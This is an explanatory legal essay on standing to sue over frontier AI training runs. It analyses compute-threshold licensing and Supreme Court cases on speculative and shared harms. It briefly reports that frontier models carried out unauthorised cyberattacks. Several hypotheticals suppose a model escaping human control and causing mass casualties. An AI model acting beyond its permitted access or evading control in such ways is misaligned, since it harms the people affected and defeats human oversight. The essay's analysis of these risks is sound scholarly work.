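# Who Can Go to Court to Stop a Frontier AI Training Run, and Does Licensing Change the Answer?

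## What would be challenged, and what must a challenger show?

Standing is the right to have a court decide a claim. In US federal courts it depends on the claimant's own stake in the dispute, so a person cannot sue a company or an agency merely because they believe it is doing wrong, even if the belief is well founded. This matters for artificial intelligence because many people want somebody to slow the companies down. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), reported a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast", but that opinion alone does not give them standing.

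Some researchers want a law requiring companies to get a licence before they start training a very capable AI model. Training would then depend on a government decision, and courts routinely review those. Whether licensing would help an outsider, meaning anyone other than the company or the government, is a separate question, and it is hardest to answer for the period before any company has applied.

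### Training runs, and why license them

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The developer (the company or person doing the training) starts with an enormous set of numbers, called the model's weights, and runs text and other data through the model. After each batch of data, a program adjusts the weights slightly so that the model predicts the data better. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, this takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Most of the computation goes into a broad first stage called pretraining. A shorter stage, fine-tuning, then shapes the model for a use such as answering questions. The developer saves intermediate copies, called checkpoints, and can test each one.

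A training run produces, in effect, a file. Anyone who copies it has the model without paying for the run. By 2024 the most capable models already cost over a hundred million dollars to train, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for a US licensing agency.

Regulators commonly check dangerous products before sale, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) thought this might be too late for frontier AI, because thieves can take a model's weights before release and dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably during development. Developers also use new models internally and show them to paid testers well before the public sees them. Some models may never go on sale, because the developer uses them to generate inventions and sells those instead. The point about internal use has become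 stronger since 2023. By December 2026, the Associated Press reported, frontier models were writing their own internal code and had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that encrypt a model during training, so that nobody can release it without a key from a third party. This would solve only part of the problem, because the developer could still misuse the model in-house. The proposal therefore also includes limits on computation that apply before any weights exist.

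Licences at the development stage are unusual, but Anderljung and colleagues give two US examples. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with a federal programme and accept inspections. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, a developer would describe the model and its data, give a timetable, predict the model's capabilities at successive checkpoints, and show its safety measures and the security of its data centres. A developer that underestimated those capabilities would risk a pause in training.

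Many people who take the risks seriously do not want broad licensing. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve it for the highest-risk activities, where other rules look inadequate, and they warned that hurried rules could lock in immature science and slow safety research along with other work. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large developers as companies rather than regulate particular models. Under such a law, there might be no official decision about any single run, and so nothing specific for an outsider to challenge.

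A licence law also has to define the runs it covers before they happen, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. The usual solution is a threshold on the number of arithmetic operations a run uses, such as 10^26. Reaching that number in 100 days would take about 11,600 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second throughout. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reports that an executive order in effect from October 2023 to January 2025 imposed reporting duties on runs above 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for runs that used mainly biological data.

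The measure is useful because it tracks risk fairly well and a developer can calculate it in advance, but it is still a proxy. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model from late 2023 with 7 billion weights that outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion, so a fixed threshold can miss a capable model. Developers could also understate their plans, and newer algorithms may let them spread a run over scattered hardware instead of one large, visible site. An outsider can therefore use the threshold to show that a run needs permission, but not as evidence that the run will hurt anyone.

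As of December 2026, no US federal statute requires a licence to train an AI model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that three serious frontier AI bills were before Congress at the start of the month, and none had become law. President Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary review before release. His administration also made Anthropic suspend access to a finished model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Neither step requires anyone to get permission to train. A June analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the President could not have imposed compulsory licensing without a statute authorising it. California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier AI laws, but the developer duties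 listed in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, are safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, none of which is a permit.

### The three-part test

The test for standing in federal court comes from the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Endangered Species Act required federal agencies to consult the Interior Department before funding projects that might wipe out a species. The department at first applied this requirement to projects abroad as well, then limited it to the United States and the high seas, and a conservation group sued to restore the original rule. The Court held that the group had no standing, so it did not decide whether the department had read the statute correctly.

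Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, required every claimant to show an injury in fact, meaning a harm that is concrete, affects the claimant personally, and has already happened or is imminent. Someone whose well turns brown after a factory opens upstream has such an injury, but someone in another state who is furious after reading about the well does not.

The claimant must also show causation, meaning that the injury is traceable to the defendant's conduct and not to the independent act of someone who is not in court. For example, a tenant can blame the upstairs neighbour for flood damage if the neighbour let the bath overflow, but would have a weak case against the neighbour if a burglar had broken in and left the taps running.

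The remaining part is redressability, which means that winning must be likely, not just possible, to help the challenger. A couple kept awake by a nightclub can ask a judge to make it close at midnight, but if three other clubs on the street play until dawn, the order may not help them sleep.

The claimant carries the burden on all of this, and it grows as the case goes on. General allegations are enough at the start. To survive summary judgment, when a judge decides whether there is anything to try, the claimant needs sworn statements of specific facts. At trial, the claimant must support those facts with evidence if the other side disputes them. The Court added that standing is harder to show for someone who objects to the government's treatment of somebody else. Every outsider is in that position, since the licence controls what the developer may do. A developer whose application failed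 would have much less trouble showing standing.

The arguments for licensing training fit this test badly. Harm from theft depends on the independent act of a thief, which makes it harder to trace to the developer. Unexpected abilities are, by definition, hard to set out as specific facts in a sworn statement. Redress is also hard to show, because several companies train frontier models. In *Lujan*, four justices pointed out that an American agency had paid less than 10% of the cost of a project in Sri Lanka, and that nothing showed the project would stop, or do less harm, without the money. That part of the opinion had no majority, but a developer's lawyers would surely make the same point about halting one run while rivals carry on.

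State courts may let more people sue. Article III of the federal Constitution limits federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies", but state courts take their powers from their own constitutions and statutes, so each state can decide who may sue. Looser state rules mainly help someone who sues the developer directly under state law, because a challenge to a federal agency's licence would ordinarily belong in federal court.

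### An example licence law, and three people who object

A hypothetical statute helps show who could sue, and when. It bars anyone from beginning a training run above 10^26 operations without a federal licence. The agency in charge publishes every application and has 90 days to decide. The statute has no clause on hearings and none that lets private people enforce it; adding either might change the answer. A developer plans a 100-day run. If it applies on day 0, the agency takes the full 90 days, and the run starts as soon as the licence is granted, the weights are finished around day 190.

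An outsider who wants to sue before the developer applies for a licence has little to challenge. No official has decided anything about the run, and the developer may have announced its plans, only bought chips, or said nothing. She could challenge the agency's general rules, or sue the developer under another law over something it has not yet done. If the developer started without a licence, the run would be illegal, but stopping it would be the government's job.

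A challenger can learn from a published application who plans to train a model above the threshold. But while the application is pending, the agency may still deny it, and courts generally review only final agency decisions.

Once a license is granted, a court could set that decision aside, but a 100-day training run leaves little time for a lawsuit. Each checkpoint is already a working model that someone could use or steal, so an order on day 60 would come after part of the feared harm had become possible. An order to stop training after day 100 would have no effect because the run would be over.

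Three people object to the run. One lives two miles from the data centre, one belongs to a national AI safety group, and one is an expert who studies AI systems for a living.

The resident has the best facts, but they may concern the data centre rather than the training run. Generator fumes, noise or a strained water supply would be concrete, personal harms. But the same chips would make just as much noise answering customers' questions, so she would struggle to trace the noise to this particular run, and refusing the licence might not reduce it. If she fears the model itself, living two miles away doesn't help her case, because a model that escapes control threatens her about as much as it threatens someone on the other coast. *Lujan* does offer her some support. The Supreme Court's example of a person who can insist on a legally required procedure was someone demanding an environmental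 study before a federal facility is built next door. A private data centre two miles away is a weaker case, and if a developer spread its run over many sites, there might be no obvious neighbour to bring a challenge.

The safety group's member is in roughly the same position as the wildlife group's members. Two of them, Joyce Kelly and Amy Skilbred, swore that they had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka respectively and meant to return, hoping to see Nile crocodiles, elephants and leopards. The Court held that these "some day" intentions, without concrete plans, were not enough, and that a special interest in the subject could not replace direct harm to a member. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed, but acknowledged that requiring the two women to buy airline tickets might seem trivial. It is not clear what comparable evidence someone could offer if they fear a model that does not exist yet.

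The expert might hope that her professional knowledge counts for more, as the wildlife group did when it claimed that anyone who works with an endangered animal has a stake in its survival anywhere on earth. Scalia replied that an elephant keeper at the Bronx Zoo could then sue over a project in Sri Lanka, which he called "beyond all reason". But Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, saw real harm to a keeper who loses any future supply of elephants, and Kennedy would not rule out a similar theory on different facts. To rely on such a theory, the AI expert would have to show that this run damages her own work in some definite way. Her expertise would make her a useful witness for another claimant on how dangerous the run is, but it does little to show that the danger falls on her in particular.

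## How likely must a feared harm be?

An outsider who objects to a training run is nearly always objecting to a harm that has not happened yet. Federal courts regularly hear cases about threatened harm, but the threat has to be close enough. The Supreme Court's stricter standard is that the harm must be "certainly impending", and its looser one is that there must be a "substantial risk" of it. The Court has not said what probability either standard requires.

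### Five guesses in a row

The U.S. Supreme Court relied on the strict phrase to decide *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). In 2008 Congress had let officials monitor foreigners abroad without identifying each target to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves such surveillance. Officials could instead get approval for general procedures and then choose the targets themselves. On the day the law was enacted, a group of lawyers, journalists, human rights researchers and others sued to have it struck down. The law barred officials from targeting Americans like them. But the plaintiffs talked by phone and email with people abroad whom officials might well target, such as relatives of Guantánamo detainees, and they expected officials to intercept their side of the conversation too.

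An appeals court let them sue because there was an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, listed what would have to happen before any plaintiff suffered harm:

1. Officials decide to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts.
2. They use the 2008 law to do it, and not one of their other surveillance powers.
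3. The special court approves their procedures.
4. The interception succeeds.
5. The plaintiffs are taking part in the particular conversations that officials intercept.

Alito attached no probabilities to these steps. He called the chain speculative and said the plaintiffs had no specific facts about whom officials were targeting. The second step also raised a causation problem, because if officials could have listened under some other law, the plaintiffs could not blame this one. A lawsuit over a training run faces a similar problem when a rival's model could do the same damage. The third step required the plaintiffs to predict a ruling, and the Court is reluctant to guess how independent decision-makers will use their judgment. Anyone who sues while a licence application is pending asks a judge to make that kind of guess about the agency.

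Long chains do so badly because the probabilities of their steps multiply. If each of five steps is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Each step would have to be about 87% likely to make the final harm more likely than not, and about 98% likely to make it 90% likely.

But counting steps can make a harm look less likely than it is. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in *Clapper*, noted that the government had made 1,676 applications to the special court in 2011, withdrawn two, and won approval for all the rest, 30 of them with changes. That makes the third step nearly certain, and if the other four stay at 80%, the overall probability rises to about 41%. Breyer also mentioned a lawyer among the plaintiffs who said the government had already intercepted some 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving one of his clients. A person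 who keeps having such conversations can be much more likely to be overheard at least once than on any single call.

In the AI case, the harm an outsider fears depends roughly on five steps: the developer finishes the run, the model turns out to have a dangerous ability, the safeguards fail, somebody uses the model to do serious damage, and the damage reaches her. If each step had an 80% chance, a single run would carry a one-in-three chance of disaster. That would be shockingly high, but a judge who followed Alito closely could still call the harm speculative. The court in *Hunt v. OpenAI* has already applied *Clapper* to fears about AI.

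The surveillance plaintiffs also argued that the law was already harming them, because they were spending money and effort to avoid some calls, talk in generalities or travel to speak in person. The majority replied that people "cannot manufacture standing" by spending money on a fear of harm that is not certainly impending. Otherwise, Alito wrote, borrowing from a judge in the court below, a plaintiff could lower the bar for the price of a plane ticket. This seems a little inconsistent with *Lujan*, where Justice Kennedy thought that airline tickets might have made a difference to the wildlife group. The difference is probably that a ticket to Sri Lanka would have shown that the traveller was going to be there when the elephants were gone, while a ticket bought to avoid a phone call shows only that the traveller is worried. An outsider who moves house or pays for extra security because of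 a training run likewise shows only worry.

In a footnote that has become important, Alito acknowledged that the Court had not always required literal certainty, and had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" that led people to reasonably spend money on avoiding the harm. He was not sure that the two tests differed, and thought these plaintiffs failed both. Breyer would have gone further, arguing that "certainly impending" had often referred to a harm's timing rather than its probability. He asked whether a court would turn away homeowners because their risk of a flood was only 60% rather than 90%.

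### Risks the Court has accepted

The footnote relied on *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). The government had deregulated a genetically engineered variety of alfalfa, and farmers who grew ordinary alfalfa feared that bees would carry the engineered gene into their fields. According to *Clapper*, they had evidence that growers were already planting engineered seed in all the major alfalfa seed areas and that their farms were well within the bees' range of at least two to ten miles. The farmers would also have to pay for testing and protective measures even if the gene never arrived, and the Court accepted those costs as an injury.

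Alito and Breyer disagreed about why the farmers had won. Breyer thought their costs were enough, since the Court had expressed no view on how probable contamination was. Alito thought they won because the evidence showed the risk was real. A majority of the Court adopted Alito's reading, which is hard for someone worried about AI to satisfy. She must show a known route by which the danger travels from the developer to her, as the farmers did with the bees.

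A year after *Clapper*, the Court unanimously let an anti-abortion group challenge an Ohio law against certain false statements in political campaigns. According to SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the group had described specific statements it intended to make and could point to past enforcement. The law firm Faegre Baker Daniels (2014) listed reasons why the threat counted as substantial, including that a state commission had found probable cause against the group over similar statements in 2010 and that anyone could file a complaint. The Court also moved the "substantial risk" test from the *Clapper* footnote into the main text, as an alternative to "certainly impending".

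That test helped a group that feared enforcement against itself. Even then, SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List, Clapper footnote 5* (2014) pointed out that the Court did not find a substantial risk of criminal prosecution. Under the example licence law, the developer could make a similar argument if it wanted to train without a licence and feared a penalty, but the outsider faces no penalty.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is more useful to her, because the harm there depended on what other people would do. The government planned to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Several states argued that households with noncitizens would fail to respond, and that an undercount of as little as 2% would cost the states federal money. Those households would be breaking the law by not answering, out of fear that the government would unlawfully use their answers against them. The U.S.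 Supreme Court still found the states' loss traceable to the question, since noncitizen households had historically responded at lower rates and their reaction was predictable. An unlawful act by a third party therefore does not automatically break the chain of causation. A person who fears that thieves will take a model's weights would want similar evidence, such as a record of thefts from comparable developers. She would still have to show what the thieves would do with the weights, and to whom.

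In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors who opposed abortion lacked standing to challenge the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to relax its rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug. The doctors did not prescribe it, but they argued that more women would have complications and that some would come to them, which would take up their time and might force some of them to act against their consciences. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that people whom a rule does not regulate must show a predictable chain of events leading from the government's action to their own injury, which the doctors could not do. Their associations also pointed to the money they had spent studying the drug and campaigning against the decisions, but Kavanaugh wrote that an organisation cannot gain standing that way. This seems to prevent an AI safety group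 from gaining standing through its spending on research and advocacy.

Kavanaugh also wrote the opinion in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), but this time the Court accepted the chain of causation. Fuel producers challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's approval of California rules that pushed car makers towards electric vehicles. The other side argued that car makers would build electric cars anyway, so a victory would not help the fuel producers. Seven justices disagreed, finding it fair to infer that car makers would sell more petrol cars if California stopped requiring electric ones. The producers did not need sworn statements from the car makers to prove it.

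The 2025 ruling changed how much a court may infer from ordinary commercial behaviour. This is more likely to help someone who expects to lose money than someone who fears a catastrophe. A translation company might persuade a judge that a better model would take its customers, although it would have to account for the rival models already on sale. A court has no comparable market behaviour from which to infer that a model will escape human control.

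In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), the Court let a congressman challenge a rule on counting postal ballots that arrived after election day, without requiring him to show that the rule was likely to cost him his seat. It reasoned that a candidate has a personal interest in the rules for counting the votes in his own election. The injury was the allegedly unlawful count, so nobody had to estimate the odds of defeat. The outsider is not competing in anything, so it is hard to find a matching interest.

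### What the D.C. Circuit did with numbers

The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) hears many challenges to federal agencies, and some have involved numerical estimates of risk. In *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), people who lived near or used a national forest said a cut in logging would make a catastrophic wildfire more likely. The court let them sue, reasoning that even a small probability of such a drastic harm could be enough.

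Ten years later, the D.C. Circuit decided *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), about a rule that allowed new production and use of methyl bromide for 2005. The pesticide damages the ozone layer, and an expert for the council, an environmental group, predicted that the rule would cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers. The judges at first dismissed the case because the yearly risk to each member was trivial. They changed their minds on rehearing, after the agency's own expert, whose model both sides were using, told them that lifetime risk was the better measure. The lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer was about 1 in 200,000 on the industry's figures and 1 in 129,000 on the agency's. The judges inferred that two to four of the council's nearly half a million members would get cancer because of the rule.

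The D.C. Circuit reached opposite results for the same chemical and the same members, depending on the period over which it measured the risk. Spread evenly over 75 years, a risk of 1 in 200,000 is about 1 in 15 million a year. The court expressly gave no opinion on whether a quantitative approach was right, and it noted that appeals courts disagreed about whether any measurable increase in a serious risk was enough for standing.

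The D.C. Circuit became much more sceptical in *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007). After a series of fatal tyre blowouts, Congress had ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to require a warning system for tyres that were low on air. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, thought the agency's standard was too weak and that some of its members would have accidents that a better one would prevent. The court said that such a plaintiff must show at least a substantially increased risk of harm and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is included. Doubling a one-in-a-billion risk might pass the first part of this test but would fail the second. Raising a 30% risk to 30.001% would fail the first part because the increase is so small, even if the total risk is high enough for the second.

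For a training run, the first part requires the outsider to separate the danger this run adds from the danger all the other models pose. The second is easier to satisfy, in theory, if she thinks the overall danger from AI is high. Someone who believes disaster is likely whoever trains the next model may therefore have a weaker case than someone who believes this developer is unusually reckless.

The D.C. Circuit also refused to treat the extra risk as an injury in itself. The judges said the risk was abstract and fell on everyone equally. They reasoned that the imminence requirement would mean nothing if calling a possible future harm a risk made it a present harm. The group also could not add up its members' claims, because 130,000 remote claims were still remote. The judges worried that after almost any agency decision, almost any citizen could argue that a different one would have been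 slightly safer.

They nevertheless let Public Citizen submit statistics, which the D.C. Circuit considered in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008). On one of its claims, the group calculated that the standard raised a member's lifetime risk of death by between 1.2 and 8.3 in 100,000. That is well above the 0.5 in 100,000 that had been enough in the pesticide case, and the harm was more serious. But the data included recalled tyres, which had mostly failed because of defects. The group had also counted the 58% of cars in which its preferred trigger would give an earlier warning and ignored the 39% in which the warning would come later. The judges called the figures unreliable and dismissed the case without saying whether 8.3 in 100,000 would have been enough.

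The group failed on another claim because it had compared the standard with only one of the two alternatives it had proposed. An outsider who urges the agency to refuse a licence, or at least to impose stricter conditions, faces a similar problem. She may have to show how much safer the stricter conditions would have made her, which is harder to estimate than the danger of the whole run.

Judge David Sentelle agreed with the result in 2008 but wanted the court to abandon probabilistic harm as a basis for standing. He thought that judges who argued over accident statistics before reaching the merits were doing the work of congressional committees. His colleagues, including Kavanaugh, wrote that they would have agreed with him if they had been bound only by the Supreme Court's precedents.

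### One disaster or many accidents

A year later the Supreme Court gave Sentelle some support. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups challenged a regulation that let certain timber sales go ahead without public comment. Justice Breyer suggested that a realistic likelihood of harm to at least one of their members should be enough. Justice Scalia, as quoted by the law review site Jotwell, wrote for the majority that accepting a "statistical probability" of harm to some member would "make a mockery" of earlier cases. An organisation must identify at least one member who has suffered or will suffer harm.

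This is a serious problem for at least the part of the pesticide reasoning about two to four cancers, since no one could say which members would get them. The part about individual risk may survive, because any named member could have sworn that she personally faced a lifetime risk of 1 in 129,000.

The difference between those two ideas matters more for catastrophes than for cancers. Suppose each of a group's 500,000 members faces a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. The expected number of deaths is 50. If the risks are independent, like those of separate car accidents, the chance that nobody dies is 0.9999^500,000, or about 2 in 10^22. Somebody in the group is almost certain to die, even though nobody knows who.

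Now suppose the risk comes from one event that would kill every member of the group. Each member still faces a 1 in 10,000 risk, and the expected number of deaths is still 50. But the chance that anyone in the group dies is now only 1 in 10,000, because either everyone dies or no one does. The chance of a death would be the same for a group of five or a person suing alone.

Statistical standing depends on many separate small risks that together make harm to at least one member nearly certain. It fails when all the members face the same single risk. A lawyer for an AI safety group therefore could not repeat the pesticide argument about a model that might escape control and kill everyone, however many members the group had. She could try it with smaller, more scattered harms, such as fraud by criminals using the model, where a large membership would make some loss very likely, but *Summers*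 would then require her to name a member who would be harmed.

*Summers* is less of an obstacle in the case of the single disaster. If the disaster would reach everyone, any member can give her name and say that she would be among the dead. But her risk is still only 1 in 10,000, which is twenty times the lifetime risk that the industry conceded in the pesticide case but far below anything that sounds like "certainly impending". Both sides in the pesticide case also used the same model of the danger. It is hard to imagine a developer and its critics agreeing on a model for a catastrophe that has never happened.

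### Weighing the odds by the stakes

Jonathan Nash (2013), in *Standing's expected value*, argued that judges should multiply the probability of a loss by its size, rather than ask only how likely the loss is. He counted any loss with a positive expected value as an injury in fact. Suppose Jones owns an investment with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being worth $1 million, and the government makes it worthless. Jones has very probably lost nothing, but he is still worse off because the investment had an expected value of $100. Nash treated small risks of death in the same way, and used the government's own figures for the value of a life to put a 1-in-100,000 risk of death at $60.

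On the same figures, the 1-in-10,000 risk in the example above would be worth $600 to each member, whether the deaths would come separately or all at once. Expected value is therefore the only approach here that treats the single disaster as seriously as the scattered accidents, which is why it appeals to people who worry about catastrophic risk. The reasoning in the wildfire decision is already close to this approach, and Sand's *Standing Uncertainty* (2015) argued that an expected-value inquiry should inform the "substantial risk" test from *Clapper*.

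Nash replied to doubts about judges' ability to estimate risk by arguing that they do it all the time, such as when they set bail or decide whether someone will suffer irreparable harm without an emergency order. He said they would not need an exact answer, since it is enough to know that the expected loss is above zero.

That reply works better for Jones's investment than for a training run. A developer would say that its model might help cure diseases, so stopping the run would also lead to deaths. Whether the outsider is better or worse off on balance would then depend on the disputed facts that the licensing agency is supposed to decide. Public Citizen lost in 2008 partly because it counted the cars in which its proposal would help but not those in which it would hurt.

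A more basic worry is that the test would keep almost nobody out. Any probability above zero, multiplied by a large enough disaster, gives a positive number, and whoever invents the worst disaster gets the largest one. The D.C. Circuit's fear that almost any citizen could challenge almost any decision would come true. *Standing and Statistical Persons* (Mank 2009) offers a cruder solution, a fixed threshold of 1 in 1 million for individuals and large organisations alike, which Congress could change by statute. A 1-in-10,000 risk is 100 times that threshold, so it would qualify without anyone assigning a monetary value to death, although the parties would still have to agree on where the 1 in 10,000 came from.

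In *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* (2024), Curtis Bradley and Ernest Young doubted that one theory could cover all these cases. They think courts and scholars ask too much of standing doctrine when probabilities are involved, and group together cases that pose different questions. The cases above partly support this view. The surveillance plaintiffs did not know whether the government was listening to them, while the tyre group knew what the rule said but not who would crash. A challenge to a training run would involve both kinds of uncertainty, since nobody would know what the model could do or whom it would hurt.

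Even Nash did not think that everyone with a positive expected loss should be able to sue. He kept one barrier, the rule against generalised grievances, and thought that judges might properly use it to bar suits over risks shared by millions of people, at least until Congress told them otherwise. A catastrophe that would kill everybody is the clearest example of such a risk.

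## Can anyone sue over a risk that everyone shares?

A generalised grievance is a complaint that the claimant shares with the public at large, and federal courts will not hear one. In 1923 the Supreme Court turned away a taxpayer who objected to a federal spending programme, because she suffered only in an indefinite way along with everybody else. If the rule depended on how many people were harmed, it would have the strange result that one family could sue a factory for poisoning its well, but nobody could sue a factory for poisoning every well in the country.

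The rule bars abstract complaints. If lead gets into a city's water, a million people may have it in their blood, and each of them has a personal injury. But in 1974 the Court refused to hear opponents of the Vietnam War who complained that members of Congress also held posts in the military reserves, which the Constitution arguably forbids. The alleged breach hadn't harmed any of the opponents in particular.

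A shared risk can look like a personal injury or a public worry. Death is as concrete and personal as an injury can be, but until it happens the claimant has only the risk. In the tyre case, the D.C. Circuit thought a risk that fell on everyone equally was abstract. In practice, judges will probably see millions of personal injuries if they think a disaster is close, and a public worry if they think it is remote.

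### Massachusetts and its coastline

The U.S. Supreme Court's most important decision on a harm shared by the whole world is *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), which concerned climate change. Environmental groups had petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit greenhouse gases from new cars under the Clean Air Act. The agency refused, arguing that it lacked the power and that, even if it had the power, using it would be unwise. Twelve states, four local governments and 13 private organisations challenged the refusal and won by five votes to four.

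Only one claimant needed standing, so Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, concentrated on Massachusetts. According to sworn statements that the agency had not challenged, global warming had raised sea levels by 10 to 20 centimetres during the 20th century, and the sea had begun to cover the state's coast. Although everyone shares the warming, the state itself owned much of that coast, including about 53 parks, beaches and other sites, and the repairs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

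The agency accepted that greenhouse gases cause warming but argued that new American cars contributed too little to matter. Stevens replied that American transport had emitted more than 1.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1999, over 6% of the world total. The agency also said that growth in China and India would cancel out any reduction. Stevens answered that regulators usually deal with large problems a step at a time, and that a cut would slow the global increase whatever other countries did. He called the risk of catastrophe remote but real, and held it was enough that a victory would reduce that risk "to some extent". In a footnote he cited the D.C. Circuit's wildfire decision, which had required a smaller increase in probability when the harm was more drastic.

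Massachusetts also had two advantages that most claimants lack. First, Congress had given people a right to challenge this kind of refusal in court. Someone with such a procedural right does not have to meet the normal standards for immediacy and redress, so Massachusetts only had to show some possibility that the agency would reconsider. Second, it was a state, and had given up powers such as negotiating a treaty with China when it joined the Union. Stevens concluded that it deserved "special solicitude". He did not say whether a private owner of the same beach would have won.

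Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, took the special solicitude as an admission that the claimants could not pass the ordinary test. If the injury was lost land, he argued, the state had to show that rules for new cars would save some of it. Those rules might affect a fraction of 4% of global greenhouse gas emissions. The model used to predict the loss had an average error of about 30 centimetres, while the expected sea level rise by 2100 was 20 to 70 centimetres. He accused the majority of using the coastline to prove the injury and then switching to the dangers of warming in general to prove everything else. I think his logic is largely right, but applied strictly it would protect every contributor to a problem with many causes.

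The reasoning on redress would help someone who objects to a training run, because the developer will say that its rivals would carry on regardless. Suppose five developers each plan a run with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. The overall chance is about 5 in 1,000, and stopping one run cuts it to about 4 in 1,000 even if the others go ahead. That run is a far larger share of the total risk than new American cars were of global emissions. But the calculation assumes that the risks add up, as emissions do. If all five developers are months away from the same dangerous capability, stopping one may change only who gets there first. An AI claimant would also have no existing harm comparable to the coastline Massachusetts was already losing to the sea.

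Being a state may now do less to help a plaintiff establish standing. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Texas and Louisiana lacked standing to challenge federal guidelines on which immigrants to arrest. The Court said the climate case was different because it concerned a petition that a statute allowed people to file. A state that sued over AI without a similar statute could not rely on Massachusetts's victory with much confidence.

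### The young people's climate case

Twenty-one young people had no such statute to rely on when they brought *Juliana v. United States* in Oregon in 2015. They argued that federal support for fossil fuels violated a constitutional right to a climate that can sustain human life, and asked the court to order the government to prepare a plan for cutting emissions.

In 2020 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one against the young people suing the government over climate change in Juliana v. United States. The judges accepted that some of the claimants had concrete and personal injuries, even though climate change affects everyone. One had left her home because water was scarce, and floods had repeatedly forced another out of his. The judges also found enough evidence of causation for a trial. The case failed on redress, because the majority believed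 that designing and supervising a national energy plan was a job for Congress and the President. Judge Josephine Staton, dissenting, compared the government to one that sees an asteroid coming and shuts down the only defences.

The Ninth Circuit ordered the dismissal of a revised version of the case in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2025. Federal support for fossil fuels continued throughout. An outsider who challenged a single AI licence would have less trouble showing that a court could provide a remedy, since a judge can cancel a licence without running national AI policy.

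### Suits to stop an experiment

A training run is more like a risky experiment than like climate change. Johnson (2016) pointed out in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that whole societies take decades to change the climate, whereas some experiments might cause a disaster through one navigation error or one collision of atomic nuclei. Blame for such a disaster would be easier to assign, but usually nothing has gone wrong yet when somebody sues.

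The chemist Linus Pauling and 38 other people sued in April 1958 to stop American nuclear tests, saying that fallout would contaminate the world's food and people's bones. Sixteen of them lived in the Marshall Islands, where the government was testing, and they added that the tests threatened their own food supply. In *Pauling v. McElroy* (1958), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to halt the series then under way. The judge found that the evidence did not clearly establish the harm, and that the possible harm did not outweigh the needs of national defence. He also held that the claimants had no standing, but he dealt separately with the islanders, whose alleged injury was the most personal. He wrote that the Constitution did not protect them because they were foreigners living abroad, and he doubted that any statute let him hear their claim.

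On appeal in *Pauling v. McElroy* (1960), the D.C. Circuit described the claimants as protesting "on behalf of all mankind" and held that this gave them no standing. The judges added that Congress had authorised the tests and that such decisions belonged to the political branches, so a claimant with a more specific injury would probably have lost too. By then the tests had been over for more than a year and the government had suspended testing. Judge David Bazelon saw too little chance of it resuming, so he would have dismissed the case but let the claimants sue again. Testing resumed in 1961, and Pauling sued again. He lost in 1964, a year after a treaty had banned tests in the atmosphere.

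Later claimants could use the National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, which requires federal agencies to study any major action that may significantly affect the environment and to publish the study. In 1977 a child in Frederick, Maryland, sued over an experiment planned at nearby Fort Detrick. Government scientists wanted to put DNA from a virus that causes cancer in mice into bacteria, and the child's lawyer argued that even a tiny escape would threaten life and health.

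The government agreed to wait until it had finished its environmental study, which delayed the experiment by about seven months. In *Mack v. Califano* (1978), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to delay it further, and the experiment went ahead. The judge was satisfied that the agency had taken a "hard look" at the danger, and he noted that the laboratory would use weakened bacteria under strict containment. He also found that none of the claimant's sworn statements showed that harm was likely.

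The most successful suit challenged a University of California experiment that would have sprayed a potato field with bacteria genetically altered to protect plants from frost. It would have been the first deliberate outdoor release of genetically altered organisms, and it needed approval from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which gave it in June 1983. Three organisations and several individuals sued. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia halted the experiment about a week before it was due to start and barred NIH from approving any others like it.

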